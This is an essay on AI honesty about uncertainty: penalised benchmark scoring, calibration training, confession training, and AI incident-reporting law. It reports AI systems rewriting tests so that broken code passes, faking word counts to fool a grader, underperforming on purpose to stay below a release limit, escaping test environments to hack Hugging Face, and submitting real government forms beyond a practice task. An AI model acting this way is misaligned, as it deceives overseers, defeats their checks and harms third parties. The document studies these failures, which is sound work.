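Yona and colleagues propose that models should instead give answers they are unsure of and say that they are unsure. A statement of doubt would be honest if the model would probably give a different answer when asked again, even if it couldn't tell whether any of those answers was true. This would address doubts the model has but doesn't report. It wouldn't address errors the model is sure of, which they call "honest mistakes" and which resemble those of the overconfident internists in Meyer's experiment.

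### Would users abandon a candid chatbot?

Wei Xing, who researches AI at the University of Sheffield, has argued that users accustomed to confident answers would quickly abandon a chatbot that often said "I don't know". If so, a company that made its assistant more candid would lose customers to companies that did not, just as a cautious adviser can lose clients to a confident one.

Yona and colleagues' simulation supports Xing on abstention, since few people would put up with an assistant that declined to answer six questions in ten. There is some evidence that users also mind answers that express doubt, though it is less clear whether they mind them as much. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (2026) describes an AI system for a quiz competition in which human captains decide whether to use the system's answers. During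 development, long explanations and hedged answers made people less willing to use them. The developers switched to short answers with a confidence score and a brief reason, which fits Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people think less of an adviser who is "not sure" but don't object to a probability. Because the developers also shortened the answers, it is hard to say how much the hedging mattered.

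People can also dislike what helps them. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several ways for an AI assistant to help people evaluate information, and the one that improved their accuracy most ranked third in their preferences. The paper warns that an assistant designed to maximize satisfaction would probably give short, confident answers. Similarly, *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which first-person expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", made users' own answers more accurate but left them less willing to act on the model's answers. A company might see that reluctance as a defect in its product, but the warning is meant to make users hesitate when an answer is wrong.

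Yona and colleagues reply to the commercial objection by arguing that doubt does not have to intrude. An assistant could mark one date as uncertain in a page of history, or one line in a program, without hedging the rest. They also exclude creative work, where users may want invention.

This reply depends on the assistant expressing doubt when it is likely to be wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often people went along with an AI partner, turn by turn. In one condition, the researchers used their knowledge of the correct answers to add doubt only to the turns where the AI was wrong. People then accepted 34% of the wrong turns instead of 59%, while their acceptance of correct turns was only slightly lower, at 74% instead of 79%, a difference that could be chance.

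Doubts based on the AI's own internal uncertainty did not work as well. Of the 42 turns it flagged, 29 were wrong and 13 were correct. Acceptance of the wrong turns it flagged fell by about 16 points, but acceptance of correct turns fell by about 18, and neither change was statistically significant. If those estimates are roughly right, the doubts made people more suspicious of correct and wrong turns alike, as we would expect from Xing's argument. Better judgment of its own accuracy would therefore make an assistant's candour more useful and more acceptable to users.

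Wording can help too. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to give each sentence a confidence score that reflected how consistently they would give the same answer. A second model then turned the scores into natural phrases suited to the reader. Human evaluators preferred these phrases to those of the best competing method 96% of the time on average. Because both methods expressed doubt, the result shows that people prefer well-worded doubt to clumsily worded doubt, but not that they prefer either to an answer that expresses no doubt.

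Market data offer only indirect evidence. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Google's Gemini for 25% and Anthropic's Claude for 7%. Yet people who had used both Claude and a competitor ranked Claude more trustworthy, whichever competitor it was. Trust evidently does not decide which assistant most people use, so a company could become more trusted by being candid and still gain few customers. But the survey did not measure how candid the assistants were, and people may have trusted Claude for other reasons, such as how it handled their data.

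The survey also found that Claude's users thought much better of it than non-users did, and Zou concludes that people come to trust an assistant by using it. If people also come to value candour through use, first impressions could be a poor guide to whether users would stay. Someone who tries two chatbots for ten minutes may prefer the one that sounds surer, but after relying on it for months they may have suffered from a few of its confident mistakes. A developer could test this by giving some users a more candid version of its assistant and comparing how many in each group still used it six months later. No company appears to have published such a comparison.

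## Scoring AI models so that guessing does not pay

Developers constantly test whether their models answer questions correctly. Most of these tests, or benchmarks, give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model therefore scores best by guessing when it is unsure, like a student in an exam with no penalty for mistakes. Forecasting tournaments rewarded honest probabilities by scoring people over many questions, and researchers have proposed similar scores for AI.

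### Why "I don't know" never wins

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. All three gave wrong answers instead of saying they didn't know. One suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third said "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

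Researchers call such plausible, confident falsehoods hallucinations. Some of them begin when a model learns to predict text. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, so a model that has rarely seen the date can only produce a plausible one. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the text mentions them many times.

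Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know. But developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, and right-or-wrong marking favours the version that guesses. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so guessing never lowers the score. Even an answer with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05.

Results from two OpenAI models show how much this can distort a comparison. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

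| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scored higher on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. Taking off even a tenth of a point for each error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. It had scored lower on the ordinary test because it left questions unanswered instead of guessing, not because it was less able to answer them.

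Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors could get a 5 or 6. They argue that a separate test for hallucinations will not change much if all the prominent tests still reward guessing.

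### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for an error. If a model answers with probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), the threshold labelled t in the paper. The table shows t for four penalties, and the expected score from answering for a model that is 60% likely to be right.

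| Penalty for an error (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Expected score at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

With a penalty of 3, for example, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should answer "I don't know".

Examiners have long taken off marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, an approach they call an open rubric. Without one, the model has no information about whether guessing or abstaining will score better. The right penalty also depends on the use. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator, so a single penalty can't suit both.

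An equivalent version of the rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for an error. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiments because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, it is clearly better to answer only when you are more than 75% sure.

The rule requires less of a model than the Brier score does. When the threshold is 75%, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer, and the score under this rule doesn't distinguish between them. Repeating the test with several penalties measures confidence in more detail.

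### Four leading models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The researchers ran the test on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

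The table shows each model's average score per question without the consistency check and with it.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, stated in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On the ordinary test, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to 9%. Accuracy also fell by ten points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. When the questions stated a penalty, the check improved every model's score, including at penalties of 3 and 9.

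Without the check, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9. A model that said "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that a model gave fewer than three right answers for every wrong one, so less than 75% of its answers were right. It should have answered only when it was more than 75% sure. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, so the stated rule affected them. But they were still overconfident, and a model that is sure of a wrong answer will give it whatever the penalty.

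Ordinary accuracy also understated Claude Opus 4.5's ability. It got 37% right when the questions stated no rule and 46% when they included an instruction to guess, because it had been declining questions that it could sometimes answer. The researchers ran all four models on their default settings, so the results are not a careful ranking. Three of the paper's four authors have worked for OpenAI, but the team published its code so that others can repeat the test.

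A practical objection is that users rarely state a penalty. Someone who asks about an elevator's weight limit expects the assistant to realise that a mistake would be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. A model could score very well under open rubrics and still misjudge how much a mistake matters when nobody has told it.

### Rewarding calibration during training

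A benchmark changes a model only indirectly, through its developer's decisions. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put a penalty for misplaced confidence into the training itself. Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the new method, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model also states its confidence, and the reward subtracts the Brier penalty:

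reward = c − (q − c)²

Here q is the stated confidence, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If its stated confidence is 60%, its expected Brier penalty is 0.24 and its expected reward is 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36. If its stated confidence is 100%, the expected penalty rises to 0.40 and the expected reward falls to 0.20.

The Brier penalty would not work on its own, because a model could avoid it entirely by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. RLCR prevents this by also giving a point for being right. The absurd answer then earns 0, which is less than the 0.36 a model can expect from an answer that it honestly reports as 60% likely to be right. A model that honestly reports a probability p of being right can expect a reward of p², so it always does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

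The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it lacks this property because its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. If RLCR used it, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected reward of about −0.07, and the model would do better with the absurd answer. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with the Brier score and other proper scoring rules that limit the penalty.

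RLCR is also related to the rule for abstaining. Suppose a model says it is 60% sure, so it answers at every threshold below 60% and abstains at every threshold above. In the version where abstaining earns t, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 100% is always (1 + the RLCR reward)/2, so training with RLCR prepares a model for every possible penalty at once.

Damani and colleagues tested the method by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed, so it often had good reason to be unsure. The table compares RLCR with ordinary right-or-wrong training. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect.

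| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error with hardly any loss of accuracy. The model with ordinary training got 63% right and had a calibration error of 37 points, which is what we would expect if it claimed to be certain every time. On the six other tests, ordinary training made the model more overconfident.

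RLCR also made the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the RLCR model was more confident in the right one 69% of the time. For the model with ordinary training, the figure was 50%, no better than chance.

In a separate experiment with maths problems, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy was again about the same. On HotpotQA, asking the model with ordinary training to think about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped that step.

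RLCR has serious limits, however. A gap of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is still large. The model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers when asked the same question several times. When the researchers showed it examples of how to analyse uncertainty before RLCR training on maths, its calibration improved, but its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects fell to 43.8%, below the 47.8% it had before any training. The model also has only seven billion parameters, far fewer than the best models of 2026, so the results may not carry over to them. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends RLCR by also using the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

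### The leader on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a benchmark that does penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without searching the web and are told that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer cancels out a right one.

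Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, and a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly (39% compared with 36%), but it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right. Artificial Analysis calls this percentage the hallucination rate.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67, and it answered 79% of the questions correctly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It abstained or gave a partial answer on the remaining 9% or so. Of the questions it did not get right, it therefore answered about 57% wrongly (12 out of 21).

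The same calculation for Claude 4.1 Opus gives about 49%. The comparison is rough, because version 1.1 has a different set of 3,000 questions and leaves out many that had become too easy. But the best models seem to have improved by answering more questions correctly, not by declining to answer more often. Users still benefit, because a model that is wrong on 12% of questions misleads them much less than one that is wrong on 31%.

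A penalty of one point permits this because it sets the threshold at only 50%. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of ten questions. If it answers them all, it will on average get six right and four wrong, which adds two points to its total. Abstaining would add nothing. A perfectly calibrated model that maximized its expected net score would therefore answer all ten, and would have a hallucination rate of 100% on them. Claude Fable 5.2's high rate is compatible with overconfidence but doesn't prove it.

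With the same answers, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 43 at a penalty of 3 and −29 at a penalty of 9. It would probably abstain more often if the questions stated those penalties. The instructions for AA-Omniscience tell a model that errors are worse than abstentions, but not how much worse.

Jackson and colleagues suggested lowering the penalty to half a point instead, because they worried that a model could rank fourth by declining every question. That would lower the confidence threshold for answering to one in three. The best model now scores 67, so declining everything no longer looks like a good strategy, and the case for also reporting scores at several higher penalties is stronger.

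### When models abstain too much

A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining mainly the questions it would get wrong, or by declining most questions. In early December, two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, was next at 8%. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, at 1%. Models of that size store few obscure facts, so they probably get such low rates by declining most questions.

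Gemini 4 Carbon's caution is more impressive, but it also has a drawback. Its net score was at most 64, because three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 took the top places. With a hallucination rate of 4%, that means it got at most about two thirds of the questions right. Whether it is worse than Claude Fable 5.2 depends on the penalty for wrong answers. A model as cautious as Gemini 4 Carbon that got 60% right and 1.6% wrong would lose to Claude Fable 5.2 by 58 to 67 at a penalty of 1, but win by 55 to 43 at a penalty of 3.

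The penalty rule also discourages needless abstention. With a penalty of 1, a model that is 90% sure gives up an expected 0.8 points by not answering. But if the penalty is 9, the same model gains nothing by answering, and if it abstains, a user who could easily have checked the answer never sees it.

The most useful reply is often an answer with a warning, but scoring rules with only three outcomes handle such replies badly. In one example from the grading instructions for AA-Omniscience, a model is asked who first proposed a famous thought experiment in philosophy. It replies that it doesn't know, but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, yet the reply counts as not attempted and gets the same score as a bare "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are too simple for phrases like "I would guess". A score based on stated probabilities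 would be better here, because it can reward a model for giving Ginet a 50% chance.

But calibration alone doesn't measure how often a model misleads people. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error. Users who didn't read the stated confidence would still be misled.

### Questions with no answer key

Both kinds of scoring, like forecasting tournaments, require a known right answer. RLCR's training program compared each answer with a stored one, which works for a date or a sum but not for advice on whether to change careers. Many questions people ask an assistant have no agreed answer, or none that anyone will know for years.

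Developers can use another language model to grade open-ended answers, but Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, even in mathematics. A model could then learn to write whatever the grader accepts, much as models trained on human ratings learned to convince their raters.

Unanswerable questions are easier to deal with, as long as the test's writers know that nobody can answer them. Damani and colleagues created some by removing the paragraphs that the model needed. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no answer that a model could find. It also argues that models can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

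For everything else, developers have to hope that a model trained on questions with known answers will also report its uncertainty accurately on questions without them. On unfamiliar tests, RLCR's calibration error was less than half that of ordinary training, which gives this hope some support. But those tests also had answer keys, so nobody has shown that the improvement extends to career advice.

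### Have developers and buyers adopted these scores?

Developers have partly adopted scoring that penalizes wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a net score that subtracts one point for each wrong answer. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but don't assign numbers to the differences. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 used plain accuracy on SimpleQA, although the test was not meant to be scored that way.

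Some comparison sites now count errors in their overall rankings. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis' main index, and avoiding hallucinations makes up 5%, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. An earlier version weighted the two equally, at 6.25% each, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*.

For the strongest models, however, learning an answer can lower the score, because the index uses the hallucination rate and not the net score. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines 9. If it learns the answer to one of those 9, its higher accuracy adds 0.10 points to the index. But its hallucination rate rises from 57% to 60%, because its 12 errors are now a larger share of the questions it didn't get right, and this takes off 0.14 points. Its score therefore falls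 even though it has made no new errors. Replacing one error with "I don't know" would add 0.24 points. The index gives the developer of such a model a good reason to reduce errors, but also an odd reason to leave some questions unanswered. Using the net score would avoid the second incentive.

The rest of the index depends mostly on whether a model completes its tasks. One of the other tests, HLE-Diamond, requires a confidence figure with every answer, but the index counts only whether the answer is right. Outside the index, Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work in which a single material hallucination reduces the score for a whole task to zero. This penalizes a model for adding an invented fact to an otherwise sound document, but doesn't reward it for admitting that it can't do the task, since handing in nothing would presumably earn zero too.

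There is less evidence about buyers. Judging by Zou's survey, most people don't choose the assistant they trust most, so few are likely to compare hallucination rates. A company that buys AI for its staff has more reason to compare them, and it can set its own penalty for wrong answers using only the percentages of right and wrong answers. A law firm might decide that a wrong answer does it ten times as much harm as a right one does good. With that penalty, Claude Fable 5.2 would score −41 on the AA-Omniscience questions, and the firm would be better off without its answers unless somebody checked them. But the firm's own questions may well be easier, and its assistant could look things up, so the firm would need to test the model on a sample of its own work before relying on that figure.

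## Getting AI models and their developers to admit errors

Better scoring can teach a model to guess less, but the model will still make mistakes, and someone has to find them and tell the people affected. In a hospital with a disclosure program, a nurse reports a wrong dose to the hospital, which then tells the patient. AI researchers have begun training models to report their own failures, much as the nurse does. Telling the people affected is up to the developers, who still largely decide what to disclose.

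### How confession training works

Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant to repair a program, and the assistant rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. It then reports that all the tests pass, which is true but misleading. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reveal such shortcuts. After the model has answered, it is instructed to write a second report, called a confession. In it, the model lists everything the answer was supposed to do, assesses whether the answer did each thing, and notes any doubts or difficult judgment calls.

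During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. The main answer earns its own reward for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, and the confession cannot change that reward. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where culprits can collect a reward for turning themselves in and still keep what they gained by cheating.

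The method depends on letting a model keep the reward it gets from cheating. Suppose a model has cheated on a programming task by altering a test. It has earned 1 point for its answer and can earn another for a confession that the judge accepts as honest. If it denies cheating, it has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. If it admits cheating and points to the altered test, the judge accepts the confession 90% of the time. The table shows the model's expected total reward in each case.

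| | Model denies cheating | Model admits cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Answer keeps its reward | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 |
| Admission cancels the answer's reward | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |

If a developer punished a model for the bad answers it confessed to, the model would therefore learn to stop confessing, much as nurses would probably report fewer errors if their hospital disciplined every nurse who reported one. The developer can still use the confessions to fix the tests so that cheating no longer works.

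The method also works only if the judge accepts honest admissions more often than false denials. Barak and colleagues expect this because confirming one specific fault is easier than searching a whole answer for faults. The judge doesn't need to know the right answer in advance, so developers could add confessions to all of a model's training. RLCR, by contrast, needed a stored answer to every question.

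### Did the model confess?

OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model to confess, and tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke cheating, hallucination and other misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all answers, including the good ones, so the share of violations it failed to confess would be higher. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of those violations.

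In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a letter from a famous chef whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences even when the count was wrong, and this often fooled the judge. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting answers that broke the rule.

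The same weak judge also scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. In the chef's case, the model confessed that the first sentence, which it had labelled "(12)", did not appear to have 12 words.

This is encouraging because an easily fooled judge could just as well have taught the model to write convincing false confessions. In Wen's experiments, for example, training on human approval made a model better at getting people to accept wrong answers. But a miscounted sentence is an unusually simple fault to admit and check, unlike poor career advice.

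Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even before training the model seldom confessed to things it hadn't done. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say that it had failed at part of the task, rather than only that it was unsure.

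Results got worse on one test, where the model read that its developer would not release it if it scored above 50%. A model might then get answers wrong on purpose. The trained model often admitted that it gave wrong answers, but not that it did so to stay below the limit. A developer who read such a confession would know that the answers were wrong but might still think the score reflected the model's ability.

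### Errors that a confession misses

According to OpenAI, almost all of the missing confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model had not recognised, which suggests that the model was rarely hiding anything. But a model that gives a wrong dose and has no sign that the dose is wrong will have nothing to confess, like the internists in Meyer's experiment who were sure of their mistaken diagnoses. Confession training helps with failures that the model can detect but would otherwise leave out of its answer.

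Barak and colleagues also warn that, in a confession, a model might answer honestly about the problems its developer asks about but never mention one the developer hadn't thought of. Developers can also look for problems in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In a first comparison, monitors that used confessions often did worse than monitors that used the chain of thought. However, many of those tests measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, which confessions aren't designed to reveal. Unlike chain-of-thought monitoring, confessions still work when a model writes out no reasoning.

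Developers should be more sceptical of what models predict about their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a description of a situation and estimated how they would act in it. Their estimates had almost no correlation with what they did (0.04), and they understated their harmful behaviour. Most of the understatement disappeared when the researchers asked about AI assistants in general. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, because predicting behaviour is harder than reporting on an answer already written, but it is a good reason not to accept a model's general assurances in place of tests.

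*Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues (2025), who trained models to admit simple factual mistakes and found that the models then also admitted to hidden goals in adversarial tests. It also notes that confession training could make a model's answers worse because it changes the same network that writes them. Its own method puts the honest reporting in an add-on that stays switched off while the model answers.

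OpenAI called its work a proof of concept, and in January 2026 Barak and colleagues were still looking forward to testing it on a larger scale. It is unclear whether any publicly available model has since had this training.

Even if OpenAI adopts the method everywhere, a confession goes to whoever asks for it, normally the developer. The programmer whose assistant rewrote the tests won't find out unless the developer passes the warning on. Similarly, incident reports at Michigan's hospitals rose sharply, but the increase didn't show that anyone had told the patients. A developer could show confessions to users, but some users might then switch to a competitor whose assistant made just as many mistakes without disclosing them.

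### What the law requires developers to report

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI itself disclosed the hack, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

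California already had a law on reporting AI incidents, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. It applies to the developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report:

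- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage
- death or injury because the developer lost control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk

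*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials decided the Hugging Face hack did not meet this threshold. Their decision is unsurprising, since three of the four definitions require that somebody has already suffered serious harm. A hospital with a similar rule would not have to report a tenfold overdose if the patient was unharmed, even though the same mistake might kill the next patient.

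The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The table compares the two laws with a demand the White House made in October 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | White House demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | The four kinds of incident above | Serious incidents, such as death or serious harm to health or property | Security incidents involving their models |
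| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Federal officials |
| How fast | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" | Immediately |
| Must they tell users? | No | No | No such duty announced |

A voluntary code of practice published with the EU rules in 2025 adds reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could fine developers of these models from August 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face hack, but that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

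California's Office of Emergency Services runs a portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary, but with the details anonymised and combined. A person harmed by a model could read that summary without realising that it included their own case. (Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require a company to notify some victims.)

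Neither law helps much with ordinary errors. If an assistant confidently invents a tax rule and a user is fined for following it, nobody has to report the error. If an assistant's wrong advice about a medicine kills someone, the EU definition might cover the case, but California's probably would not, because the developer had not lost control of the model in the usual sense.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which the company had opposed, to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover an incident like the Hugging Face hack, but not every unauthorised action. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and says California should make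 sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. As late as 30 November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reported that companies decided how, when and what to report.

### What happened to companies that disclosed

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load, so the model found the real one on the department's website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department did not process any of the applications. OpenAI's proposed change to SB 53 probably would not cover this case, because the department's form was open to the public.

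Anthropic told the State Department about applications that the department might never have connected with the company, much as the Lexington hospital told a family about a fatal error they would probably not have discovered. But Anthropic's disclosure was neither quick nor complete. The model submitted one application in May and the others in August, and Anthropic told the department on 8 October, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The delay may only mean that Anthropic found the applications late. Its public report the next day did not name the affected systems.

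The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new AI task force, responded by declaring that all AI companies must immediately disclose and remedy such incidents. It specified no penalties. A few days later it put an official in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to the federal government.

On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. They demanded documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC uses such demands to gather evidence for possible lawsuits. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force. A company that reports an incident to this task force is therefore informing a body whose co-chair could take the company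 to court.

LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and then sued it on 16 November, arguing that a lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI had disclosed the hack less than four months earlier, when California's reporting law did not require it to. The lawsuit concerns the safeguards, not the disclosure, but other companies may still conclude that it is safer not to disclose hacks.

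Developers are more tempted to stay silent about an error when the victim is unlikely to find out otherwise. A company like Hugging Face has a good chance of noticing that someone has broken into its systems, so a developer gains little by hiding a hack and will look worse if the victim reveals it first. A government office that receives a few incomplete forms may not notice anything unusual. Legal consequences are most likely to discourage disclosure when the victim suspects nothing, as is the case for many patients with a missed diagnosis.

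The FTC's inquiry could also make companies more open. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has asked for both marketing materials and incident records, so it can compare what a company advertised with what the company knew. A company that promised safety while hiding its failures is at greater risk of FTC action than one that disclosed them.

But the subpoenas also give companies a reason to keep fewer records. A large collection of confessions would document a model's failures, and a regulator could demand to see it. A company worried about this might not collect confessions at all, and would then know less about its own models.

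There is no good evidence yet of which effect is stronger. Curi described disclosures as continuing in mid-October, but that was before California sued. We would learn more from how companies handle the next incident that outsiders haven't noticed, but that is hard to observe.

### Legal protection for people and companies that report

According to CalMatters (2025), SB 53 protects employees who report dangers if their work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw evidence of a hack might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

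The companies themselves have less protection. SB 53 keeps their reports confidential but does not give them immunity, and it allows the state to share the reports with federal agencies. In November, the Super Intelligence Force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Such limits might reassure a company worried about the FTC, but they would not by themselves stop a state attorney general or a private victim from suing.

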